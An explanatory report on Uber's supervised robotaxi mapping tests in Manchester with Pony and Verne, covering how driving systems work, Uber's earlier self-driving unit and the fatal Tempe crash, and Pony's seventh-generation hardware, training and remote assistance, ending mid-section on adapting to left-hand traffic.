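# Uber's robotaxi tests in Manchester with Pony and Verne

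## What a robotaxi is and who does what in Manchester

A robotaxi is a car that drives itself and carries paying passengers on request, usually through a phone app. People also use the word more loosely for a car that steers and brakes itself while a trained person sits in the driving seat, watches, and takes over if something goes wrong. British law treats this person, known as the safety driver, as the car's driver, with the same responsibility as any other driver. Driverless cars, which have nobody in the driving seat, already work as taxis in several American and Chinese cities. Newsday reported in September 2026 that Europe has been more cautious.

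News broke on 14 October 2026 that Uber had started testing robotaxis in Manchester with two partners, the Chinese self-driving company Pony (Pony.ai) and the Croatian fleet operator Verne. The cars have safety drivers and carry no passengers. *Uber and Pony AI take robotaxis to Manchester* (Browning, 2026) reports that the companies have set no date for a service and have not disclosed how many cars are on the streets.

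### How a car drives itself

A practised human driver does several jobs at once, mostly without noticing, but engineers have to separate them. *Technology*, an older page on Pony's website, lists the usual ones: finding out where the car is, recognising what is around it, predicting what everything will do next, then planning a path and following it. All of these rely on data from sensors, typically cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses).

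A robotaxi first has to work out where it is. A phone's satellite positioning can be off by several metres, which is too imprecise for staying in a lane about three metres wide. Pony aims for centimetre accuracy by combining several sensors. A common method is to compare the sensor readings with a detailed map from earlier drives, which is one reason many developers want to map a city before doing anything else there.

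Recognition, which the industry calls "perception", means identifying objects such as buses, cyclists and traffic cones from millions of sensor readings. Pony combines hand-written rules with deep learning, in which engineers train software on large numbers of examples.

Prediction is difficult because people on the street have not yet decided what to do. For each road user, Pony's software produces several possible paths, each with a probability. If someone is standing at the kerb, for example, the software might assign a 90% chance that they wait and a 10% chance that they step out (these numbers are invented). A car that acted only on the likelier path would continue at full speed, and one time in ten the person would step out. The sensible plan is to slow down early and keep enough room to stop, so the planning software has to account for how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely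 it is. It then chooses a path and a speed and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The whole cycle repeats many times a second with fresh readings.

Engineers call this set of tasks the "dynamic driving task". iTeh's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and scheduling the trip. Even with a flawless driving system, a taxi business still needs somebody to find passengers, enter their destinations and clean the seats.

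### Level 4, and where it stops

The standard scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, an association of engineers. The scale, set out in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. At Level 2 the system helps with steering and speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions and can prompt a human to take over, with at least several seconds' notice. A Level 4 system needs no human to take over as long as the car stays within stated limits of place and conditions, and a Level 5 system has no such limits.

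Pony describes its system as Level 4, which differs from Level 3 mainly in what happens when something breaks. The standard gives the example of a Level 4 car that works only within a city centre and has a serious fault. The car switches on its hazard lights, moves to the side of the road, parks and summons help. The stable, stopped state at the end is a "minimal risk condition". In *Our Technology*, a newer page, Pony describes cars that keep going after a fault until they can pull over somewhere safe, because a car that stops in a live lane may get hit from behind. This is Pony's account of its design, not a test result.

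SAE assigns levels by the role that a system's designers intended for it, not by how it performs. In SAE's example, a motorist who stops watching the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver, but is filling it badly. "Level 4" on a press release therefore describes what Pony's engineers set out to build, and is no evidence of how well the system drives in Manchester.

In British trials the safety driver keeps full responsibility, so the cars do not count as "self-driving" under the government's guidance to local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). A car using a Level 4 system can therefore still be, legally, an ordinary car with an ordinary driver.

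The "stated limits" are called the operational design domain. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a specification from the British Standards Institution, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". It sorts these conditions into three groups: scenery, which is everything that does not move, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights; environmental conditions, which are mostly weather; and dynamic elements, which are the things that move, including other traffic and the car itself. The conditions can depend on each other, so a system might have a top speed of 70 mph in the dry and 40 mph in the rain.

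The government's guidance offers simpler examples, in which a domain might be a list of streets or include the condition "not in snow". If it starts snowing mid-trip, a car with that condition has left its domain, even on a street it has driven many times. In Khastgir's scheme, it can then switch to a reduced mode of driving or manoeuvre to a safe stop. If a safety driver is on board, the obvious response is for them to take the wheel. Passengers would notice the domain mainly when the service is unavailable, such as on a snowy day.

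Limits on where the cars can go already apply in London, where Uber offers rides in cars with a driving system from the British company Wayve. These cars can travel within the capital but not to its airports, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). That restriction might be technical or commercial. Developers usually start with a narrow domain and widen it as the evidence comes in. How much they have to widen it depends on the city, and a useful service in Manchester would have to operate in rain.

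### From mapping to paid rides

A robotaxi company goes through roughly five stages in a new city: mapping, testing, supervised rides, driverless testing and driverless paid rides. This unofficial reconstruction draws on what companies have done in Zagreb and London, and on the British government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), which distinguishes "trialling" with a safety driver from "piloting" without one. Companies can overlap or reorder the stages.

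Mapping means driving a city's streets, with a safety driver at the wheel, to record lanes, signs, signals and kerbs in detail before the system relies on them. The company learns the fixed layout its software must handle, including places where tall buildings or dense trees interfere with positioning, but almost nothing about how well the car drives.

Not everyone thinks this stage is necessary. In September 2021 Wayve tested a system trained in London in five other cities, including Manchester, without first giving it any data on them. Virgin's *Wayve tests autonomous cars in new cities* puts the distance at more than 610 km over three weeks, and notes that the Manchester routes had more pedestrians, bus lanes and traffic lights. It calls the results promising, which is a modest claim. Still, the trial shows that developers can choose whether to use a detailed map.

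During testing, the system drives and has to respond to moving people and vehicles. The safety driver supervises, and there are no passengers. Chan (2026) described a Wayve car on a test run in London in February 2026, driving down a congested road past jaywalkers, cyclists and roadworks. Mapping could not have prepared the car for those jaywalkers. At this stage a company can start counting how often the safety driver has to step in, though the count's usefulness depends on the routes driven. A nervous driver will also intervene more often than a relaxed one.

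Supervised rides carry members of the public in a car that drives itself with a safety driver on board. London reached this stage on 3 September 2026. Passengers do things that test engineers don't, like standing on the wrong side of the road or asking to stop where stopping is illegal. The rides also give some idea of whether people want the product. Nordqvist reports that in London, a customer who requests an ordinary Uber may get one of the Wayve cars at no extra cost, and can accept it or switch to a conventional ride. The share who switch would be a useful measure of demand. But when a safety driver takes over, nobody finds out whether the car would have managed alone.

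Only driverless testing can answer that. With nobody in the driver's seat, the car has to rely on its own ability to stop safely and on remote assistance, which is help from a person elsewhere when the car is stuck or its software can't determine what to do. British guidance limits this help to advice, so the remote worker cannot act as a substitute driver. But a company needs government approval before it removes the safety driver, so most of its evidence that the car is safe without a human has to come from tests with one on board. Uber and Wayve still lacked that approval for London in September, and Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, could not tell Newsday how long the process would take.

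Finally, paid driverless rides show whether a robotaxi service works as a business. A supervised robotaxi still has the cost of a driver as well as expensive equipment, so it can hardly undercut an ordinary taxi. According to newmobility.news' *Pony.ai and Uber plan over 2,000 robotaxis in Europe* (2026), Pony runs paid driverless services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and says its operations cover their costs at city level in several markets. However, costs in Guangzhou are a poor guide to costs in Manchester.

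A "commercial" robotaxi service charges fares, but it can still have someone in the driving seat. Pony's commercial service in Zagreb began in April 2026, and driverless passenger testing followed five months later, as Sia (2026) reported from a company post in *Pony.ai launches Gen-7 Robotaxi testing in Manchester*.

Manchester is at the first stage, mapping. The announcements call this "testing", which is true in the broad sense, but Browning says more specifically that the cars are mapping the streets and that the current work is to prepare them for the city's roads. It is hard to predict how long the remaining stages will take, because the two nearest precedents differ so much. In Zagreb, the partners were testing on public roads in March 2026 and running a commercial service in April. In London, Wayve had already trained a system by September 2021, and the first Uber passengers rode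 in its cars five years later.

### The three companies

Pony was founded in 2016 and is listed on stock exchanges in New York and Hong Kong. It makes the driving system, meaning the software, sensors and computers, and puts it into other manufacturers' vehicles. The cars in Zagreb, for instance, are Arcfox Alpha T5s, a Chinese electric model.

Verne, named after the novelist Jules Verne, has worked on self-driving taxi services since 2019. Auto Express describes it as a stand-alone operation from the Rimac Group, the Croatian business best known for very fast electric cars. Verne originally planned to bring a vehicle of its own design to Manchester, but it now looks after cars that use another company's technology.

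Uber, which started in 2010, runs an app for booking rides, mostly with human drivers. It once tried to build self-driving cars itself but gave up, and it now supplies customers to companies that have the technology.

The partners' roles for Manchester are the same as in Zagreb. Pony supplies the driving system, Verne manages the local fleet and Uber brings the passengers. Uber also handles booking, payment and customer service, according to the companies' August release, *Pony.ai and Uber Expand Partnership to Deploy Over 2,000 Robotaxis in Europe* (2026). In practice the roles overlap a little, because Verne has its own booking app and finds some of the passengers in Zagreb too. Uber also intends to invest in Verne, according to the March announcement, *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber Partner to Launch Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026).

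Verne's role as fleet operator is the easiest to underrate. A fleet operator owns or runs the cars, and charges, cleans, repairs and recovers them. The standard's list of fleet functions for driverless cars, in the text that iTeh carries, also includes checking that each car is fit to go out, handling emergencies and breakdowns, arranging remote assistance, and answering to the police and emergency services. A human taxi driver does most of these tasks. Without a driver, each one has to be assigned, and the three companies involved could disagree about who is responsible for what. The British pilot scheme allows joint applications, but an applicant has to describe which organisations are responsible for the deployment.

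The Zagreb model does not show who pays for the cars in Manchester either. Verne owns the fleet in Zagreb, but under the August agreement, different partners can fund and own the cars in different markets. Neither Sia nor Browning names an owner for the Manchester cars.

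## Before 2025: Uber's own self-driving cars and Verne's first plan for Manchester

Uber's and Verne's current work in Manchester differs from what each company first planned. Uber spent five years and more than a billion dollars on its own driving system, and Verne designed a taxi with no steering wheel.

### Why Uber wanted its own system

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), began in 2015 with 40 researchers in Pittsburgh. By April 2019 it had about 1,000 staff, according to VentureBeat's report on Uber's IPO filing.

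Travis Kalanick, who co-founded Uber, once called self-driving cars "existential" to the company, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019). A large part of each fare goes to the driver, so a rival with no drivers to pay could charge less and take Uber's customers. Kalanick therefore wanted Uber to have self-driving cars first. By 2019, however, Uber was telling investors to expect a long period of "hybrid autonomy", in which it would still rely on human drivers.

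Carrier Management (2019) took the cost from the same filing: $230 million in 2016, $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018, or about $1.07 billion in total. This is only a rough guide to what the cars cost, because it includes other projects, such as flying cars, and leaves out 2015 and everything after 2018. Uber had built more than 250 self-driving cars with the money. At least one competitor, Cruise, was spending more.

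Investors still backed the project after one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in March 2018. In April 2019, Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion at a valuation of $7.25 billion, according to a joint statement carried by the Toyota Research Institute.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 driven by Uber's software, with one safety driver on board, hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, examined the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash almost moment by moment.

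The road was dry and had working street lights. The woman was crossing where there was no pedestrian crossing, but the car's radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. At 44 mph, the car needed only 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. It had plenty of time, and the software wasted most of it:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
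| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
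| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's way |

The sensors tracked her the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would walk across the road. Whenever its classification of her changed, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. Without that history, it usually predicted that she would stay still. If a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software also considered how that type of object normally moves, and a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally travels along it.

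The word "pedestrian" never appears in the table. Uber's software could recognise pedestrians, but its designers had not programmed it to expect that people might cross away from a marked crossing. Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this, and their training covered it.

The braking rules made things worse. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, roughly three quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, and also limited how quickly braking could build up. If avoiding a crash required braking beyond these limits, the software held off braking for one second without alerting the safety driver. Uber worried that false alarms could make a car brake violently for nothing, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over.

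After the pause, the software braked hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the crash less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the one-second pause probably did less harm than Uber's limits on braking. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the pause began. Under Uber's limits, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, so braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Full braking from the first instant might just have stopped the car in time. The four seconds of bad predictions before the pause probably did more harm than either the pause or the limits.

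The Volvo also came with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber had arranged for this to switch off whenever the company's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not rank competing commands. But Uber's replacement did not do everything the factory system could.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the British organisation Thatcham Research also staged the crash on a closed course, using a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot, so it would probably have done better than Uber's experimental car.

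### The limits of a safety driver

The safety driver, who was the last safeguard against a crash, was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and did not look up until one second before. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this.

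The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak oversight of its safety drivers, Arizona's light regulation, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment.

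The problem went beyond one driver. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber had caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule, even though it rarely checked the videos from its in-car cameras. It had no record of ever reviewing this driver's videos, and had given her an award for her performance.

The NTSB attributed the Tempe driver's distraction to "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying proper attention to a machine that nearly always works. Researchers have found it in settings such as air traffic control and industrial monitoring. It gets stronger as failures become rarer, so improving a driving system can make its human supervisor worse at the job. The Tempe driver had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times with the software in control, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

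Uber had also removed a safeguard, the second person in each test car. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while the other took notes on a laptop. After fitting a tablet that made note-taking easier, the company gave both jobs to the person in the driving seat, which allowed it to run more cars. That person now had to look away from the road occasionally as part of the job, and nobody sat alongside to notice if they looked away for other reasons.

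Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. A test programme can therefore have a fairly ordinary crash record while its software contains a lethal flaw. Safety drivers may still have prevented many collisions, but the list doesn't show how many.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people. A new camera sounded a chime if the person in the driving seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in that seat to four hours a shift and required a break after two.

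The engineers also changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency without the one-second pause. They also found a way to leave Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

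The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit an application before testing, including a plan for dealing with inattentive safety drivers. It also asked the federal road safety regulator to make safety self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. At the time, 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

Any supervised test, including those in Manchester, has the same weakness. A person in the driving seat is a safeguard only if the company manages their shifts sensibly and checks that they are watching the road.

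### Uber pays Aurora to take the unit

Uber gave up on building its own self-driving system in December 2020. Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, reported that it sold the unit to Aurora Innovation, an American self-driving start-up. Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) explains that Uber handed over the unit and $400 million in cash in exchange for a 26% stake in Aurora.

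The deal valued ATG at about $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion the year before, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). About 1,200 employees were due to move to Aurora. Smart Cities Dive (2020) reported that Uber still planned to offer self-driving rides and had agreed to work with Aurora to put self-driving vehicles on Uber's network.

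The crash had interrupted testing for nine months, but Uber's immediate reason for selling was financial. The pandemic had badly hurt its revenue, and Canadian Manufacturing's *Uber, hard hit by pandemic, sells its robot vehicle division* presents the deal as a quicker path to profit. Uber also got rid of its flying taxi division that week.

Since then Uber has left the driving technology to partners. One of them, Wayve, installs its system in Ford Mustang Mach-Es in London, according to CleanTechnica's *Wayve & Uber Can Now Deploy Robotaxis in London* (2026). This saves Uber most of the development costs but does not fully resolve Kalanick's worry, because a partner that controls the cars and has its own booking app, as Verne does in Zagreb, could in principle try to operate without Uber.

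### Verne's car without a steering wheel

Verne started in 2019 as Project 3 Mobility. Its founders were Mate Rimac, the founder of the Rimac Group; Marko Pejković, who became chief executive; and the designer Adriano Mudri (Mobileye, 2024).

Rimac wanted to sell rides rather than cars. He told a conference in May 2024 that the company would come to a city with a large number of vehicles and depots, called "motherships", for cleaning, servicing and charging them. He dismissed other start-ups' small self-driving shuttles as "toasters", according to Auto Express' *Rimac boss hatches ‘mothership’ city mobility plan with P3 Mobility autonomous car*. The company still needed to raise more money then.

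The European Commission had already approved €179.5 million of Croatian state aid for Verne's robotaxi project in June 2023, according to the EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *European Commission approves €179.5 million state aid to robo-taxi project* (2023). The carmaker Kia was also a shareholder, Just Auto reported.

In 2021 local media expected the Zagreb service by 2024, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Rimac Autmobili starts preparations for introduction of electric robot taxis in Zagreb* (2021). By early 2024 the target had slipped to 2026, according to Total Croatia News' *Fleet of Rimac Robotaxis Coming by 2026, Says Boss*, and the Croatian news site Index was complaining that two years had passed without a prototype. CarExpert reported, however, that around 100 engineers were working on the project in Warwick, England, and that the company was using a Renault Espace people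 carrier as a test vehicle.

The company unveiled its car on 26 June 2024 and took the name Verne. Autocar's *Rimac launches Verne as radical UK-bound self-driving two-seater* describes an electric hatchback with a 43-inch screen in place of a dashboard and no steering wheel, pedals, side mirrors or windscreen wipers. Mudri justified the two-seat design by saying that nine out of ten rides carry one or two people.

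Verne chose Mobileye Drive, a self-driving system from the Israeli company Mobileye, rather than writing its own driving software. The system combines cameras with radar and lidar. Mobileye crowdsources its maps, so it does not depend entirely on sending its own mapping cars to each new city.

Leaving out the steering wheel freed up space, but it also ruled out the usual step between testing and a driverless service, in which a safety driver can take over. Verne could test Mobileye's system in other vehicles, but its two-seater could carry passengers only once the technology and the law were ready for a taxi with no human backup. The Tempe crash had shown how unreliable that backup can be, but doing without it requires a much better driving system.

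Verne planned to launch in Zagreb in 2026, then in Britain and Germany in 2027. It expected to have several hundred cars in Zagreb once the service began, according to *Rimac Introduces Robotaxi*, an account from SAFU, the Croatian agency that oversees EU-funded projects. Verne was also building a 28,000-square-metre factory near Zagreb to supply the other cities.

### Manchester and the 11 agreements

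Manchester was part of Verne's plan from the launch. Car Throttle's *The Verne Is A Driverless Taxi From The Man Behind The Bugatti Tourbillon* listed it among the European cities due to get the cars from 2027.

Auto Express was more cautious, warning that Mobileye's technology was not yet ready for unrestricted use and that the first services would have to stay within defined, controlled areas. It said some cities might introduce measures to reduce or even eliminate private car traffic alongside Verne's arrival.

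Sam Li, a senior innovation officer at Transport for Greater Manchester (TfGM), the city region's transport body, told the magazine that it was "trying to understand exactly how Verne will be integrated". This falls far short of approving a taxi service.

At its launch, Verne said it had signed agreements with 11 cities in the EU, Britain and the Middle East and was negotiating with more than 30 others, according to International Fleet World's *Rimac’s new electric ‘robotaxi’ service to start in 2026*. Earlier, carsales had put the number of agreements at five, and Mobileye's February 2024 announcement had put it at nine. The final count is unclear because Autocar treats the 11 cities as additional to Zagreb and other accounts don't.

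In 2021, Rimac spoke of "cooperation agreements" with several cities, according to IoT World Today's *Hypercar Maker to Introduce Self-Driving Taxi*. Neither Verne nor TfGM appears to have published the text of one for Manchester. The phrase most likely meant that a city was willing to work with Verne on a possible service. Manchester's agreement can hardly have been a firm commitment, since TfGM was still working out how the cars would fit in.

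Verne later built its two-seater. McDee (2025) reported in *Mate Rimac beats Tesla to the punch with the Verne robotaxi fleet* that 60 finished prototypes were in a car park in December 2025. But when Verne opened its Zagreb service four months later, it used Pony's driving system in Chinese cars with steering wheels.

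## 2025: Uber's agreement with Pony and how Pony's car drives itself

On 6 May 2025, more than four years after giving up on its own driving system, Uber announced that it would put Pony's robotaxis on its app.

### What the two companies agreed

Uber and Pony described their deal in *PONY AI Inc. and Uber Announce Strategic Partnership to Advance Autonomous Mobility* (2025). They planned to start later that year in "a key market in the Middle East" and then expand to other countries. Customers who requested a suitable ride might be offered a Pony car. The cars would carry a safety driver until the companies were ready for a driverless commercial service.

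This promise was fairly vague, since the companies didn't name the market, give a fleet size or price, or mention Europe. On 8 October 2026, Pony announced its plan to test in London, as Browning (2026) reported in *Uber to bring Pony AI’s robotaxis to London network alongside Wayve*. News of the Manchester tests followed six days later.

The deal gives Uber access to expensive research. Pony spent $60.1 million on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, according to its Chinese-language results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). At that rate, it would spend about $240 million a year, roughly half of what Uber's self-driving unit and its sister projects cost in 2018. Pony says its cars now cover their own costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but the company made an operating loss of $68.7 million that quarter on revenue of $44.6 million.

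Pony, in turn, gets customers, because many people in Manchester have Uber on their phones and hardly anyone has Pony's own app, PonyPilot. In China, people book Pony's cars through PonyPilot or through other companies' apps, which collect the fare and keep a fee.

The Next Web's *Uber, Pony.ai, and Rimac’s Verne announce Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service* (2026) lists the Chinese developers Momenta and WeRide among Uber's other partners, and the ride-hailing company Bolt among Pony's. In London, Pony's cars will compete with Wayve's on the same app.

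### The seventh-generation system

Pony launched the current version of its technology, the seventh generation (Gen-7), in April 2025 in three electric models: the Toyota bZ4X, the Arcfox Alpha T5 from the Chinese carmaker BAIC, and the Aion V from another Chinese carmaker, GAC. According to Pony's third-quarter results, all three now carry paying passengers in China with nobody in the driving seat.

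Sia reports that the Manchester cars use Gen-7 but doesn't name the car model. The Arcfox is the best guess, because the same three companies use it in Zagreb.

Most of what Pony has published about the hardware is in its annual report for 2025, which it filed in Hong Kong as *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026). It lists the following sensors:

| Sensor | Number per car | Main use |
|---|---|---|
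| Lidar | 9 | Measuring shapes and distances, by day or night |
| Camera | 14 | Seeing in all directions, including signs and signals |
| Radar | 4 | Measuring distance and speed, including in rain and fog |
| Microphone | 4 | Probably detecting sirens and horns |
| Wade sensor | 2 | Detecting water on the road |
| Collision sensor set | 1 | Detecting an impact |

The car also has satellite positioning and motion sensors, which help the software locate the car on a detailed map. Pony has added a system that cleans the sensors in bad weather.

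Pony says the sensors can detect things up to 650 metres away. A car travelling at 30 mph takes about 48 seconds to cover that distance, far longer than it needs to stop. In a city, buildings and buses usually block the view at much shorter distances. On a street lined with parked cars, range matters less than how soon the system detects a child stepping out between two of them.

A long list of sensors is only mildly reassuring, because Uber's car in Tempe detected the woman in plenty of time and still hit her.

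Pony's software runs on a computer with four Drive Orin chips, which Nvidia designed for self-driving cars. The sixth-generation system, which Pony developed with Toyota and introduced in 2022, had one or more of these chips, according to *Pony.ai Announces New Generation Autonomous Driving Compute Platform* (2026). The processors check each other's output, and some of the software can move to a different type of processor if the first one fails.

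The bigger change from the sixth generation is the price. Pony says in *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026) that it has cut the cost of its driving kit's parts by 70%. It expects its 2027 robotaxi, including the car itself, to cost less than 230,000 yuan (about $33,000) in China. A car built for Europe could well cost more.

### What happens when something breaks

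Pony duplicates the car's sensors, computers, power supply and actuators, which are the parts that physically steer and brake it, because there is no human driver to take over if one fails. In an ordinary car, a driver whose power steering fails can still steer to the side of the road with effort.

The annual report describes three modes of operation. The car runs in normal mode when everything works. If the system detects a fault, it switches to a "degraded safe mode", in which the car drives itself to a safe place. If the fault is too serious for that, the car enters a last-resort mode and stops in its lane without hitting anything. The two fallback modes run on hardware physically separate from the main system, so a single broken component shouldn't disable everything.

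The last mode is the least attractive because a car stopped in a live lane may get hit from behind. In central Manchester, where trams share some of the streets, it could also block a tram line. Where Pony describes these modes, it does not report how often its cars end up in each one, which would be more useful to know than the design.

### How Pony trains the software

Recognition, prediction and planning used to be separate pieces of software. Pony's engineers had to add rules by hand whenever a new situation came up, and some information was lost between one piece and the next. Pony now trains much of this chain together, from the sensor readings to the car's path, an approach called "end-to-end". Its engineers spend more of their time choosing good examples for the software to learn from.

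They have kept some hand-written rules as a sanity check, such as that pedestrians don't usually move faster than 10 metres per second and that cars don't usually drive through barriers.

The training starts with recordings from real roads. Pony's cars collect too much data for people to look through, so software searches it for unusual situations. A model labels what is in them, and workers check the labels. The system learns basic skills, such as staying in a lane and slowing down for a bend, from examples of human driving.

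Learning by imitation has limits, because human drivers make mistakes and recordings contain very few examples of the rare situations that cause serious crashes. Recordings also can't show how other road users would have reacted if the car had driven differently. If the software brakes earlier than the human driver did, the cyclist in the recording carries on exactly as before.

The next stage therefore takes place in PonyWorld, a simulator Pony has used since 2020. It generates streets, traffic and the sensor readings a car would get there. The simulated drivers and pedestrians react to what the car does. Engineers can make the road slippery, send a child running into it, remove a manhole cover or drop debris from the vehicle in front.

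In the simulator, the software learns by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning. It drives through a situation many times and gets a score each time, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Deciding what to score highly is difficult, because rewarding only safety would teach the car to stay parked, while rewarding speed too much would teach it to drive aggressively. Pony asks people to rate examples of driving for safety, comfort and efficiency, then trains a scoring model on their ratings so that it can judge far more examples than people could.

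Finally, Pony tests each new version in simulation and on real roads, partly to check that fixing one problem hasn't caused another. The cars then make new recordings, and the cycle starts again. PonyWorld 2.0, which Pony launched in April 2026, is supposed to find the software's weak spots automatically and direct the search for more data on them.

Pony estimates that the simulator can produce more than ten billion miles of driving data a week, about 250 times the distance its robotaxis had driven on real roads by March 2026. But the usefulness of this data depends on how realistic the simulator is. For example, ten billion miles with pedestrians who always used marked crossings would not have prepared Uber's software for the crash in Tempe. Pony said in April that further improvement depends increasingly on making the simulator more realistic.

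Some of Pony's other claims are harder to accept. It expects to be able to train the system in 95% of extreme weather conditions, but it's not obvious what this is 95% of. It also says that it designs the software for "zero critical missing", meaning that the software detects every object and anticipates every path the object might take. In the risk section of the same annual report, Pony warns that it "may not always be able to accurately predict" where another road user is going. Risk sections tend to be gloomy because companies write them to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this warning is still much more plausible than "zero critical missing".

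### A hard case: two cars and one gap

Pony gives the example of its car and a human-driven car reaching a junction at the same moment. Each car's best move depends on what the other does. The same problem comes up when two cars meet on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides and only one can get through.

Pony handles this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, and with "conditional prediction". The software predicts what the other driver will do if Pony's car waits and what they will do if it moves.

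Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Say that a collision costs 1,000 points and a short delay costs between half a point and 3 points, depending on its length. The software compares three options:

| Pony's car | If the other driver gives way | If the other driver goes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 40% chance; both wait, cost 3 | 60% chance; short delay, cost 1 | 1.8 |
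| Drives on at normal speed | 90% chance; no delay, cost 0 | 10% chance; collision, cost 1,000 | 100 |
| Creeps forward, ready to stop | 70% chance; slight delay, cost 0.5 | 30% chance; stops and waits, cost 2 | 0.95 |

Driving on is by far the worst choice, even though it would work nine times out of ten. Waiting is safe, but the other car may wait too. Creeping forward is best because it signals an intention to go and leaves time to stop if the other driver doesn't give way.

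The real software has to do this with continuous speeds and several road users at once. It also has to keep revising the probabilities because the other driver is reacting too. Pony says game theory makes its cars ten times safer in rush hours and on congested roads, but it made the claim without explaining how it measured this.

The answer also depends on local habits. If the 70% in the last row were 20%, the car would stop more often and make less progress. British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone through, although the Highway Code tells them to flash only to warn others that they are there. A system that learned to drive in Guangzhou has to learn that a flash in Manchester usually means the other driver is giving way, but occasionally means they are not.

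### Help from a distance

If a road has closed unexpectedly or traffic has jammed completely, a human remote assistant can suggest another route or tell the car to pull over. Pony says its assistants cannot steer, accelerate or brake. The car's software does all the driving, so a bad suggestion or a slow connection shouldn't by itself cause a collision.

This arrangement fits the British guidance on remote assistance. It also saves money, because one assistant can look after many cars. The annual report mentions "a fleet" for each assistant without giving a number, but in 2025 Pony told investors it was aiming for one assistant per 30 cars by the end of that year.

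Whether one assistant should cover 30 cars depends on how often the cars need help. If each car needed two minutes an hour, 30 cars would keep the assistant busy for the full hour, and some cars would have to wait for help. If each needed two minutes a day, the assistant would spend most of the time waiting, with the same risk of boredom and inattention that safety drivers face.

Averages can also mislead here, because cars tend to need help at the same time. A power cut that knocks out the traffic lights in a city centre could leave dozens of robotaxis needing help within a few minutes. An operator in Manchester would have to plan for such surges as well as for ordinary days.

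### Getting the system ready for Britain

The most obvious change is driving on the left, which affects much more than lane choice. In Britain, the difficult turn across oncoming traffic is a right turn. Traffic goes clockwise around roundabouts, and cars joining them give way to vehicles from the right. Cyclists and bus stops are usually on the left. Software that has driven for years in China, where traffic keeps right, has learned to expect many hazards on the opposite side.

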